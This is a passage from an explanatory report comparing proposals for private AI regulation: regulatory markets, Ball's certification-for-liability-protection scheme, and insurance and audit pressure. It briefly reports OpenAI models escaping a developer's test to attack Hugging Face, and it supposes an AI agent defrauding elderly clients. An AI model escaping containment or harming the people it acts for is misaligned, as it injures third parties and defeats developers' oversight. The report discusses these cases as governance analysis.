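In the other main example, companies sell facial recognition in several countries. Each government wants the technology to treat demographic groups fairly, but the governments have different targets and trust different methods. Seven private regulators offer their services. Regulators 1, 2 and 3 audit training data to check that it represents the population. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 run statistical tests on samples of the system's behavior in use. Regulator 7 assembles jury-like panels to decide whether test cases show fair treatment.

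In Hadfield and Clark's hypothetical, Canada licenses all seven private regulators. Japan does not trust the juries, and the United Arab Emirates does not trust checks on training data alone.

| | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators 1, 2 and 3 | Audits of training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| Regulators 4, 5 and 6 | Statistical tests of results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
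| Regulator 7 | Human panels | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

Company X hires Regulator 1 and can sell in Canada and Japan. Company Y hires Regulator 4 and can sell in Canada, Japan and the Emirates. Company Z hires Regulator 7 and can sell in Canada and the Emirates. If the Japanese market is valuable enough, Z can also hire Regulator 6. Regulator 6 is licensed in the other two countries too, so Z would keep Regulator 7 only if it had some other reason to like Regulator 7's panels.

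The countries don't have to agree on what fairness requires. Canada and Japan may care about different groups, so Company X may have to give different guarantees about its training data in each. It still bears the cost of meeting each country's target, but it saves money by preparing for only one kind of audit, by one organisation. If each country insisted on its own method, a company selling in all three might have to pass a data audit and a statistical test and also convince a jury.

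The saving depends on the overlap between the licences. Suppose Canada licensed only Regulators 1 to 3, Japan only 4 to 6 and the Emirates only 7. A company that wanted all three markets would need three regulators, and would be no better off than before. Hadfield and Clark expect overlap to develop, though no treaty guarantees it, because regulators want licences in many countries and governments want companies to sell in theirs. In the original example, competition would be strongest among Regulators 4, 5 and 6, because any company that wants all three markets has to choose one of them.

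Hadfield and Clark prefer this to a common rulebook because they think many countries will never agree on one. They point to an effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after about twenty years, largely because the countries could not coordinate the necessary changes to their laws. Under the less ambitious programme that followed, private auditors inspect a manufacturer once, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. Hadfield and Clark report that the number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This suggests that countries can share private inspectors without adopting the same law. However, the auditors check how a manufacturer manages quality, which is easier to agree on than whether an algorithm is fair.

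The same arrangement could work within a country. In the drone example, San Francisco and Los Angeles could each accept regulators that the other had licensed. It could also work between rival countries. The United States and China would not have to agree on technical standards for AI, because each could license only the regulators that met its own goals.

Even under licensing, Company Z could lobby Japan to accept the juries, and a country with a small market might give in. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this pressure but reply that Japan would keep the legal right to refuse, which it might have given up in a treaty. They also see an advantage for poorer countries, which could rely on checks that richer ones had already made. The 2019 and 2023 versions warn that governments as a whole might then spend too little on oversight, each hoping that another would do the work. The 2026 version keeps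 the advantage but leaves out the warning. The danger is real because a lenient regulator that deceived one large country would have an easier time in every country that relied on that country's judgement.

### Why a market, and what it would pay for

Without using private regulators, a government could set outcomes and let AI companies find their own ways to achieve them, as Canada does with toy manufacturers. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators mainly to attract investment in regulatory technology.

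Clark and Hadfield compare private and public research budgets in their 2019 paper. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. Companies can also spend money to defeat regulation. They cite carmakers whose software recognised an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it. Clark and Hadfield conclude that AI companies will have strong incentives to outwit a regulator, and that a regulator will almost certainly need AI of its own.

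They also want to draw people out of AI companies, where most of the expertise is. An engineer who has spent years making self-driving cars work may be the best person to build a system that monitors them, but has no obvious way to sell one. If the law required car companies to buy such services, the engineer could start a business and raise money for it. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's own safety and policy team becoming a start-up that showed governments its tools worked and then sold them to AI companies. In the red-teaming example, nonprofit research groups would either attract donations on the scale of those OpenAI received when it was founded, or become companies and look for investors.

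Financial regulation offers a partial precedent. In 2014 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, described his dream of a regulator tracking the global flow of funds on a bank of monitors, almost in real time. But the compliance tools that financial firms bought mostly turned existing legal rules into code. Hadfield and Clark would have the government specify only the outcome, and the private regulator would develop the technical requirements as well as the software to enforce them.

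They add that businesses in a regulatory market would notice problems that governments overlook. AI disrupts existing regulation even where it causes no new harm. Regulators of medical devices, for example, are used to judging a product that stays the same after they approve it, and now have to decide how to handle one that keeps learning. They are also used to trials on human patients and may have to judge simulated trials. People at device companies see these difficulties early, but a regulator has good reason to be wary when a company it oversees asks for different rules. An independent business could make money by finding a solution.

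This is a reasonable case for paying outsiders to develop new methods. But investors will fund what customers buy, and the customers are the regulated companies. These companies will pay for a cheaper way to satisfy the licensing authority, but they won't willingly pay for a better way to find faults the authority doesn't ask about, even though that could be very valuable to the public. Investment in the right technology therefore depends on the authority's standards, which the authority has to raise as methods improve. The expert group in the bioweapon example would do this if it could keep up.

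### Too few firms, collusion, switching costs and political will

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets as an additional tool for governments, suited to some uses of AI but not others. Their conditions make frontier AI an awkward place to start. They write that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. If there were five frontier developers and each regulator needed at least two clients, the market would have room for only two regulators. Revoking one regulator's licence would then give the other a monopoly. A global market would help by adding clients, but it wouldn't increase the number of frontier developers worldwide.

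In markets with many clients, such as hiring and lending, the authors worry instead that one regulator might grow too large or that regulators might collude, for example by agreeing to keep fees high or to stop investing in better methods. Competition law and limits on market share could reduce both risks.

Switching regulators can also be difficult even when they don't collude. England and Wales have had several competing regulators of legal services since a reform in 2007, but each regulates particular professional titles with their own training requirements. An individual solicitor therefore can't easily move to another regulator, and Clark and Hadfield found that the competition existed mainly in theory. An AI company could also find it hard to switch if it had built its systems around one regulator's software.

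When firms can easily switch regulators, regulators have more reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark accept that some regulators might help their clients cheat, but hope that competitors will expose them, since honest regulators lose business to dishonest ones. Such reports would be useful, but a rival that was also cheating would have good reason to keep quiet. The main defence is still government oversight, which failed in Hadfield and Clark's two warning cases, credit ratings and Boeing.

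In the 2026 version, Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the model can't make up for a lack of political will. A government may be afraid of slowing its own AI industry, especially if it believes it is in a race. They raise this about the United States, whose lead over China makes any regulatory mistake seem damaging. This may be the most serious limit they list, because every other safeguard needs an authority willing to use its powers. A government that won't confront AI companies directly is unlikely to revoke the licence of a regulator those companies like.

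Too much political attention could also be a problem. After a serious accident, legislators might start dictating technical details again and push the private regulators aside. Companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator, and investors would have less reason to fund one.

The 2026 version also warns that new organisations and unfamiliar procedures could make regulation harder to understand, and so easier for a dishonest company to exploit. The system would also do little about people who download a powerful model and ignore the law. Hadfield and Clark say governments need other tools for those people.

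### What changed between 2019 and 2026

The central mechanism has barely changed since 2019, but the authors' reasons for the system and how much they concede have changed more.

The 2019 version described how a government could run a pilot and how an industry could start without the government, both of which the 2023 version dropped. Drone manufacturers, software developers and delivery companies, for example, could form a consortium that set criteria and authorised regulators, including units of its own members under rules on independence. The consortium would plan from the start to hand its role to a public agency. This might get the system going sooner, but until the handover the industry would control the body that authorises its regulators, which is close to the self-regulation Hadfield and Clark criticise.

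In 2023 the authors added the argument about technical and democratic deficits and the seven facial recognition regulators, and cut their studies of other industries to a short warning. In 2026 they added the red-teaming example and the comparison with financial software, and wrote more frankly about political will and the government's need for expertise. In the closing pages of that version they write, slightly more loosely, that legislators would have to create incentives for companies to buy private regulators' services, although the model still requires companies to buy them.

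Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, presents regulatory markets alongside two other proposals: a register of frontier models and a system for registering and identifying autonomous AI agents. She calls all three legal infrastructure, meaning the rules, institutions and processes that produce and carry out other rules. She argues that most debate about AI law is about which limits to impose, and neglects the infrastructure a state needs before it can impose any.

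Hadfield first proposed the register in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it used to train a model, where the data came from and how many parameters the model had. It would also disclose its safety tests and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep the information confidential. The threshold for registration would start just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and would move as the technology advanced. Hadfield explains that the threshold marked the point at which the state could no longer see what companies were building, and was not an estimate of where danger begins.

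Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work, and would face penalties if they didn't. This would spread enforcement across the market and put pressure on foreign developers too. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

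Such a register could fill two gaps in the regulatory market. The licensing authority would get information about models independently of the private regulators it judges, and the government could stop a dangerous model without first finding fault with the model's regulator. The register still would not show whether a model was safe enough, because Hadfield's proposal requires developers to disclose their tests but not to run or pass any particular ones.

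## Ball: voluntary certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Under Ball's proposal, frontier developers could choose whether to seek certification from a private regulator. A developer that met the certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Those that opted out would remain subject to ordinary law.

Ball wants the scheme to be voluntary and varied partly because nobody knows what the right rules are. *On Private Governance*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that nobody can yet formally evaluate how safe or reliable an AI system is, and that governments should generally avoid using law to pursue goals they can't define. Private bodies have more freedom to experiment because they can't imprison people who break their rules. But if certifiers can't evaluate safety either, a developer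 could receive legal protection for passing tests that show little about safety.

### The seven elements

The scheme has seven parts:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license certifiers. A certifier must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of industry.
2. AI developers may opt in. A certifier publishes standards for safety and security, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one once a year.
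3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from all tort liability for harm that results when others misuse its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The safe harbour does not apply to a developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
6. A certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that doesn't comply with its standards.
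7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, for example one that ignores its clients' breaches.

Under the fifth element, certified developers keep their protection from lawsuits over ordinary carelessness. Suppose a developer's staff misread a test result and release a model that helps criminals empty people's bank accounts. If a court would call this careless but not grossly so, the victims could sue an uncertified developer but not a certified one. They could still sue the criminals, but would recover money only if they could find them and the criminals had enough to pay.

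A federal commission would have fixed seats for officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, plus members appointed by Congress and the president. In a state, the attorney general and the heads of public research universities could fill the fixed seats. The commission could license and investigate certifiers and revoke their licenses, but it would have no general power to make rules. When judging an application, it could consider only how well the certifier could reduce the harms that tort law covers, mainly injury and loss of property. It couldn't reject a certifier for ignoring algorithmic bias, for example. Lawmakers who wanted to include bias would have to offer matching protection from civil rights claims.

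Ball would place few restrictions on how certifiers work because he expects AI to change what they can do. They might use it to write new tests automatically or to monitor developers continuously. They would probably need to, because the only check the seven elements require is an annual audit, and Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly. A model could therefore change about fifty times between audits.

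Many of the people qualified to run a certifier would come from the frontier developers, and some would own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Each rule would make a certifier more independent but also harder to staff.

Ball would prefer a federal law. A state could act alone, and the same certifiers could work in many states, but a developer with protection in one state could still face lawsuits in another.

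### Certifying companies instead of models

The certificate covers a whole company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating companies rather than particular models or uses. Their main example of a model-based law is California's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

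Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and they often restart failed training runs. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing power used in either case, and different states might decide differently. Companies could also adjust their methods to stay just under the limit.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a model that is very capable of acting autonomously but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone.

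Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI services are more like banking than like drugs. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

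Regulators can check spending more easily than computing operations, and a threshold this high would spare start-ups. But it would also miss a small company that cheaply modified someone else's model in a dangerous way. This matters less in a voluntary scheme, where the threshold would only decide who may apply for protection, and Ball is willing to have certifiers for start-ups too. A more serious problem is that a certifier who found one unsafe model would have to either withdraw protection from the entire company or leave it in place. The certifier would lose more money by withdrawing protection from a larger company.

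### Which lawsuits could still go ahead

Ball's first proposal, in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, would have protected certified developers from every tort claim in the state. The safe harbour in his paper is narrower and covers only harm from misuse by others. Certified developers can still face claims under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, and tort claims over harm from their own use of their models.

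| Event | Could a claim against a certified developer go ahead? |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to defraud strangers | No, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| A model escapes from the developer's own test and harms another company | Yes |
| The developer breaks a consumer protection law | Yes, under that law |
| A customer gives an AI agent a lawful task, and the agent harms a third party | Probably, because nobody misused the model |

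The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a real example of the case in the second row. A certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a tort claim over the attack.

The narrowing matters for lawsuits like Megan Garcia's. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, her 14-year-old son had used a Character.ai chatbot heavily and died by suicide, and Google and Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle her claim. Ball's first version would have blocked a claim like hers against a certified company unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The version in the paper would probably allow it, because the claim did not depend on someone misusing the chatbot to hurt another person.

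The last row of the table could cause the most disputes. AI agents increasingly act on their own, and a developer would have good reason to blame the customer's instructions for whatever went wrong. A reader asked Ball what would happen if a certified start-up's agent, meant to give elderly people financial advice, cheated them out of millions of dollars. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball replied that it would depend partly on whether the developer had deployed the agent itself or sold the model to another company that did. He added that such a serious failure would probably point to misconduct by the developer.

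Since January 2026, companies in California haven't been able to escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The victim still has to prove that the AI caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. In a state with both this law and Ball's safe harbour, a certified developer would gain a lot by persuading the court that the customer had misused the agent.

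### The case against liability for misuse

Ball thinks tort law is reasonably well suited to companies that use AI and to physical products such as self-driving cars. But he objects to holding the developer of a general-purpose model liable for what its customers do.

Ball's main argument is that AI will become a platform technology, one on which most other activity depends. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* adds railways and the internet as examples, and notes that the providers remain liable under various statutes. Ball says the United States limits tort liability in these industries because their products have so many uses that legislation and regulation are better ways to address the harm. Many of these industries are also among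 the most heavily regulated in the country.

A company is usually liable for negligence only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one ape finds and sells spring water that gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. Almost everything people do requires intelligence, so the seller could foresee almost any crime. If sellers were liable for all those crimes, nobody would sell the water. Ball fears that courts could put AI developers in the same position.

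Ball also doubts that judges and juries should write the first detailed rules for frontier AI. They have no special knowledge of it, and the order in which they address issues depends on who happens to sue. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they produce no precedent. Lawyers also tend to pursue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. He expects that if Manus caused harm, victims would sue Anthropic first, however small its share of the blame.

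Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, while the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. In the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines, about 85% of the money reaches them. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Ball acknowledges that later reforms, including limits on some kinds of damages, made the system more predictable.

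Finally, liability can discourage honesty. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but very serious danger that no outside researcher knows about and that would be expensive to fix. Hyperdimensional points out that the developer has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court the harm was unforeseeable.

### The case for making developers pay

Supporters of liability usually argue that a company takes more care when it has to pay for the harm it causes. Ball partly agrees. He imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, and says it would be unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and taxpayers. He thinks developers must bear a meaningful share of the cost, but wants them to do so by meeting a certifier's standards before anyone is hurt.

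Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston who specialises in AI liability, replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the safe harbour narrows a developer's incentives. A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, while one with a safe harbour only has a reason to do what earns that protection. For example, suppose a $1 million filter would prevent an expected $3 million of fraud, but the certifier's standards don't mention it. If victims could recover their losses from the developer, it would save money by installing the filter. With a safe harbour, it would save money by leaving the filter out, though it might still install it to protect its reputation. The developer may also be the only one that knows the filter would work.

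Another weakness of the comparison with phones and electricity is that AI developers have more control over how their product is used. A power company can't tell whether a customer is using a computer for fraud, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and close suspicious accounts. Ball himself lists resisting manipulation and monitoring use among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. The comparison works better for models that anyone can download, because their developers lose this control. Ball fears that any liability rule would in practice make these developers pay however careful they had been, since a company that keeps its model private can always do more to secure it.

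The spring example also fits strict liability better than negligence. Under a negligence rule, the seller would pay only for failing to take reasonable precautions, and perhaps no precaution would keep the water from thieves. SB 1047, the bill Ball criticises most, relied on negligence. His stronger argument is that nobody can predict what a jury will consider a reasonable precaution in a field where experts disagree.

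Both sides accept that liability works poorly for the worst disasters. Ball wrote on Hyperdimensional that a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI developers other than the largest technology companies, and that companies tend to ignore risks on this scale because they can't do much about them. Weil agrees that a judgment larger than a company's value deters it no more than a judgment equal to that value. He would require developers to insure against losses that private insurers can cover, and let courts award extra damages after near misses. Ball doubted that such an insurance market could exist yet, because insurers lacked the data to model the risks.

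Ball has a good case that lawsuits are slow and unpredictable. The Garcia settlement, for example, ended a prominent case without a final ruling on what care a chatbot company owes its users. This is a reason to give companies clearer rules, but doing so doesn't require removing the victim's claim altogether. Ball's own softer versions of the safe harbour would keep more of the claim.

### A ceiling or a presumption

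One softer version would limit the safe harbour by the size of the harm. It might cover only incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, or fewer than a certain number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would get weaker protection or none.

The law would have to define what counts as one incident. If criminals used a model for 10,000 frauds a day and took $5,000 each time, the losses would pass $500 million after ten days. A court could treat this as one incident above the limit or as 100,000 separate incidents far below it. Courts usually work out the damage during a lawsuit, but here someone would have to estimate it beforehand to determine whether a lawsuit was possible. Ball proposes that the law name a neutral party to make the estimate.

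A ceiling on the protection would restore liability for very large harms, where Ball expects liability to influence companies least. This objection is weaker for the richest developers, because a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars could survive a $1 billion judgment and so would have a reason to avoid one.

The weaker protection is a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The court would start by assuming that a certified developer had been careful enough, and the victim could present evidence that it hadn't. Legislators could use this presumption either only above the ceiling or for every misuse claim. The victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption's value depends on how much extra evidence the law requires. Ball thinks some developers might not join if they got only a presumption.

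A presumption would let courts correct a bad certifier, because a victim could argue that the certifier's standards had missed an obvious danger. But juries would again be judging technical questions, which Ball wanted to avoid.

Supporters of private certification have moved towards the softer version. Fathom, the group where Ball developed the proposal, now favours a rebuttable presumption that a certified company met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, also offers mild protection. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit can help a company reduce its liability for AI harms.

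### The shared penalty

The safe harbour gives developers a reason to get certified, but not to choose a strict certifier. To keep certifiers from competing for clients by lowering their standards, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of the certifier's clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

In Ball's example, Companies A and B both use Private Regulator C, the most lenient in the market. Company B's models cause major harm after C fails to supervise them properly. The commission revokes C's licence, and Company A loses its protection too. If A had expected this, it would have chosen a stricter regulator.

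Whether A would do so depends on the costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lenient certifier saves a company $20 million a year, and that a year without protection costs the company $80 million in added legal risk. Let *p* be the amount by which choosing the lenient certifier raises the yearly chance of revocation. Leniency pays as long as

*p* × $80 million < $20 million, or *p* < 25%.

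The company would choose the strict certifier only if leniency added more than 25 percentage points to the yearly chance of revocation. That is a large increase for a penalty that Ball wants the commission to use only after serious misconduct.

The result depends on how long a company takes to find a new certifier and whether revocation also exposes it to claims over past harm. The table uses the same invented savings of $20 million.

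| After revocation, the company | Cost of revocation | Leniency pays until the added yearly chance of revocation reaches |
|---|---|---|
| finds a new certifier in three months | $20 million | 100% |
| goes a year without protection | $80 million | 25% |
| goes a year without protection and owes $400 million for past harm | $480 million | about 4% |

Ball's original illustration comes closest to the first row. In Hyperdimensional, two imaginary developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, share a lax certifier called ARO. Ganthropic releases a model without fixing a well-known weakness, because the fix would take a lot of computing power, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general discover that ARO had secretly agreed to overlook such weaknesses, and ARO loses its licence. Ganthropic struggles to find another certifier, while BlopenAI, which has done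 nothing wrong, can move to one easily.

This is fair to BlopenAI, but it removes most of BlopenAI's reason to avoid ARO in the first place. A compulsory waiting period would strengthen the penalty, but it would also punish BlopenAI for behaviour it couldn't see, because competitors don't normally get to inspect each other's safety work.

Claims over past harm would have more effect. Ball suggested in the comments on Hyperdimensional that the law could make a company retroactively liable for harm serious enough that it lost its certification. This would concentrate the penalty on the company that caused the harm, and in the illustration it would make leniency a bad choice even if revocation were quite unlikely.

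### Would a government revoke the licence?

These calculations assume that the commission would act. When a reader asked what would stop a "very cavalier" certifier, Ball pointed to state oversight and the threat of revocation. He called revocation "a really expensive thing for a state to do", so the harm would have to be quite bad before a state did it. He saw this as an advantage because it would make certifiers care most about major harms.

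But revocation does more damage when the certifier has a larger share of the market. Suppose that a lenient certifier with one small client faces an added 30% yearly chance of revocation. In the illustration with an $80 million penalty, other developers should stay away. If the four largest developers joined anyway, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day, and the commission might become so hesitant that the added chance fell to 10%. Choosing the lenient certifier would then be profitable for all of them. Ball designed the penalty to stop developers from crowding into a lenient certifier, but it could fail to deter them if enough of them join.

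Accounting offers some evidence for this worry. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl writes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its business after auditing Enron, but Scholl attributes this to customers leaving.

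The commission would also have to recognise bad work. Weil argues that this takes a public body expert enough to question certifiers' technical judgments and independent enough to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would need private certifiers much less. Ball could answer that catching misconduct is easier than writing every standard. In the ARO example, investigators only needed to find a secret deal, but a certifier that honestly believed in weak tests would leave no such evidence.

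Smaller penalties would be easier to use. The commission could fine a certifier, stop it from taking new clients, or re-audit each client and remove protection only from those that failed. Ball's seven elements include none of these. He calls the shared penalty a blunt instrument and intends it to be one, so that the commission revokes licences only for serious misconduct. But the commission could then do little about a mediocre certifier until its licence came up for renewal.

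A government could also be too willing to punish. *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk's March 2026 interview with Ball, discusses the conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to renegotiate these limits, Anthropic held to them, and the department cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk. The dispute did not involve a safety failure. A commission with presidential appointees could face pressure to use its power over a certifier's licence to punish in a similar way. Ball's limits on what the commission may consider would help only if courts enforced them.

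### Would developers join when it mattered most?

Ball described the scheme in Hyperdimensional as "all upside" for developers, since they can leave at any time and lose only the liability protection. This makes the scheme easier to pass into law, but it also lets developers avoid a demanding certifier. A developer could hold a certificate for years and then leave when the certifier objected to a new model.

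In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht broadly supports Ball's approach but thinks developers are most likely to leave the scheme when they are building the most powerful systems. He argues that a developer that believed its next model would transform the world might not worry about lawsuits, because it would expect the world to be very different by the time it was judged. A government can acquire powers to intervene before a release, but Ball's certifiers would have little basis for opposing a developer that had left.

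The government would therefore need its own experts for such cases, and Leicht worries that it would let this expertise decline once private bodies handled the everyday work. Ball's paper partly addresses this concern by listing early government access to models, for national security tests, among the practices a good system should encourage. Certifiers could require their clients to give this access, but a developer that left the scheme could refuse.

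Ball thinks the present tort system is unpredictable and harmful, and said he "rejects the casino". Leicht replies that Ball's scheme would discourage lawmakers from fixing that system. The safe harbour attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits, so fixing tort law would remove the main reason to get certified. Companies in other new industries, which have no safe harbour, would still be subject to the old law. An essay in The Dispatch made the same argument in July 2025.

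This tension is real, but Ball has two possible answers. He wants the scheme to compete with ordinary tort law, so if reform made lawsuits reasonable and developers stopped joining, he could treat that as the result of a fair test. He also expects a certificate to have commercial value, particularly for developers that sell to regulated customers such as banks and hospitals. But if customers valued the certificate enough, developers would seek it without a safe harbour, and the public would not have to give up its right to sue.

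Leicht's remaining concern is national security. A government might exempt the most important models because private certifiers couldn't keep the models' details secret, and the scheme would then cover only the rest. Or it might impose such expensive security requirements on certifiers that few could enter the market, which would make it even harder for the commission to revoke a licence.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was also interested but uncommitted. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, he wrote that private governance had many appealing properties and deserved a serious hearing, partly because it might be politically feasible. He commented on a shared copy of Ball's post, and Ball answered some of the comments. They reached no conclusion, and Brundage said he wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had written.

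### Ball's views in 2026

After publishing the paper, Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff author of the government's AI Action Plan. He has since left. By 2026 he was more openly concerned about government pressure on AI companies. On the podcast EconTalk, he warned that governments could gain leverage over private companies, and that legal categories such as "surveillance" no longer matched what AI can do. Stout (2026) reports in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that Ball still saw a strong case against broad rules written in advance, but found the risks from AI in cyberattacks and biology hard to dismiss.

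Stout thinks both warnings count against private certification. Certifiers need government licences, access to companies' secret systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so in his view the scheme reorganises state oversight without replacing it. He would instead control access to dangerous capabilities, for example by checking customers' identities. Ball's paper already accepts that certifiers depend on the government, since it describes the government commission as the source of all their authority.

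Nothing in these accounts suggests that Ball has given up the idea. Weil wrote in July 2026 that Ball likens it to bank supervision, which fits Ball's preference for regulating companies rather than models. But Stout's point about legal categories applies to the safe harbour, which depends on whether a court can tell if a person misused a model or the model went wrong by itself.

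## Tomei and colleagues: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence

Ball's safe harbour would reward certified developers by protecting them from some lawsuits. Tomei and colleagues want dangerous companies to do worse financially than safe ones, through higher insurance premiums, lost sales or a lower share price. Investors seeking good returns would then move their money towards safer companies without a government telling them to.

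This works only if AI risk becomes a financial risk for the company that creates it. Suppose two developers sell similar models, but one model causes $50 million more harm each year. If its developer has to pay for that harm, investors who know about it will value the company less. If the victims bear the cost, or nobody outside the company knows about the harm, investors will favor whichever company is growing faster.

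Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure, meaning that free buying and selling leaves society worse off than it could be. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality and the developer's advantage in knowledge an information asymmetry. Governments usually respond to market failures with regulation, but governments can fail too, by acting late, writing vague rules or favouring whoever lobbies hardest. Tomei and colleagues recommend market pressure alongside regulation and don't claim that markets alone would protect the public.

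### No licensing authority and no duty to buy

Unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, Tomei and colleagues' proposal has no licensing authority and no general duty to buy anything. A developer could do without insurance and audits if it could pay for its own losses and find customers and investors who didn't mind.

Nobody sets a required result either. An insurer wants to pay fewer claims, a customer wants a product that works, and an investor wants a return. These aims only partly overlap with public safety.

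This approach has the advantage that pressure on companies can start before a legislature acts. Insurers also have a reason to be strict that certifiers lack, because an insurer that approves a careless company has to pay the claims, while a certifier keeps its fee unless someone punishes it. The two approaches can work together. A licensed private regulator's approval could earn a company cheaper insurance, or a government could make insurance compulsory, as almost every American state does for drivers.

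### Who applies the pressure

| | Who applies the pressure | What they need to know | What the AI company can gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers, and the reinsurers that share their losses | How often a system fails and how much a failure costs | Cheaper cover, or no cover |
| Auditing | Auditors, and the customers, insurers and investors who rely on them | Internal records, test results and how the system behaves | A trusted certificate, or a damaging report |
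| Procurement | Large buyers, including governments | Whether the product meets the buyer's requirements | A contract, or exclusion from bidding |
| Due diligence | Investors and lenders, before they commit money | Safety record, lawsuits and likely future losses | Cheaper capital, or a refusal |

An audit has little effect unless someone else acts on it. Tomei and colleagues use Zoom, the video-call company, as their case study. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Zoom of falsely telling users for years that their calls had end-to-end encryption. Under the settlement, an independent assessor has to examine Zoom's security every two years. Ordinary users could hardly have discovered the problem, so an expert inspection was valuable to them. But a government agency had to force Zoom to accept the inspections. Auditors of AI also have fewer agreed tests than auditors of computer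 security.

The case study for procurement is NASA's Apollo programme. NASA bought integrated circuits in large numbers when the technology was new, and its suppliers had to meet demanding reliability standards to keep its business. A large customer can shape a whole industry this way, because a supplier that improves its product for one buyer will often sell the better version to everyone. But NASA knew what it needed, and its own astronauts would suffer if a part failed. A hospital that buys a chatbot has a similar interest in accurate medical answers, but much less in whether another customer uses the same model to plan a cyberattack.

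Many AI buyers also have less bargaining power than NASA had. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A company that pays $200,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss could recover at most $200,000. CSIS adds that large developers protect customers against copyright and similar claims, but not against claims over injury, discrimination or AI-driven cyberattacks. Even large companies accept these terms because they have only a few frontier suppliers to choose from.

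Governments have more power as customers, but they may not use it to make AI safer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into contracts. The Department of War was pressing for fewer restrictions in its dispute with Anthropic.

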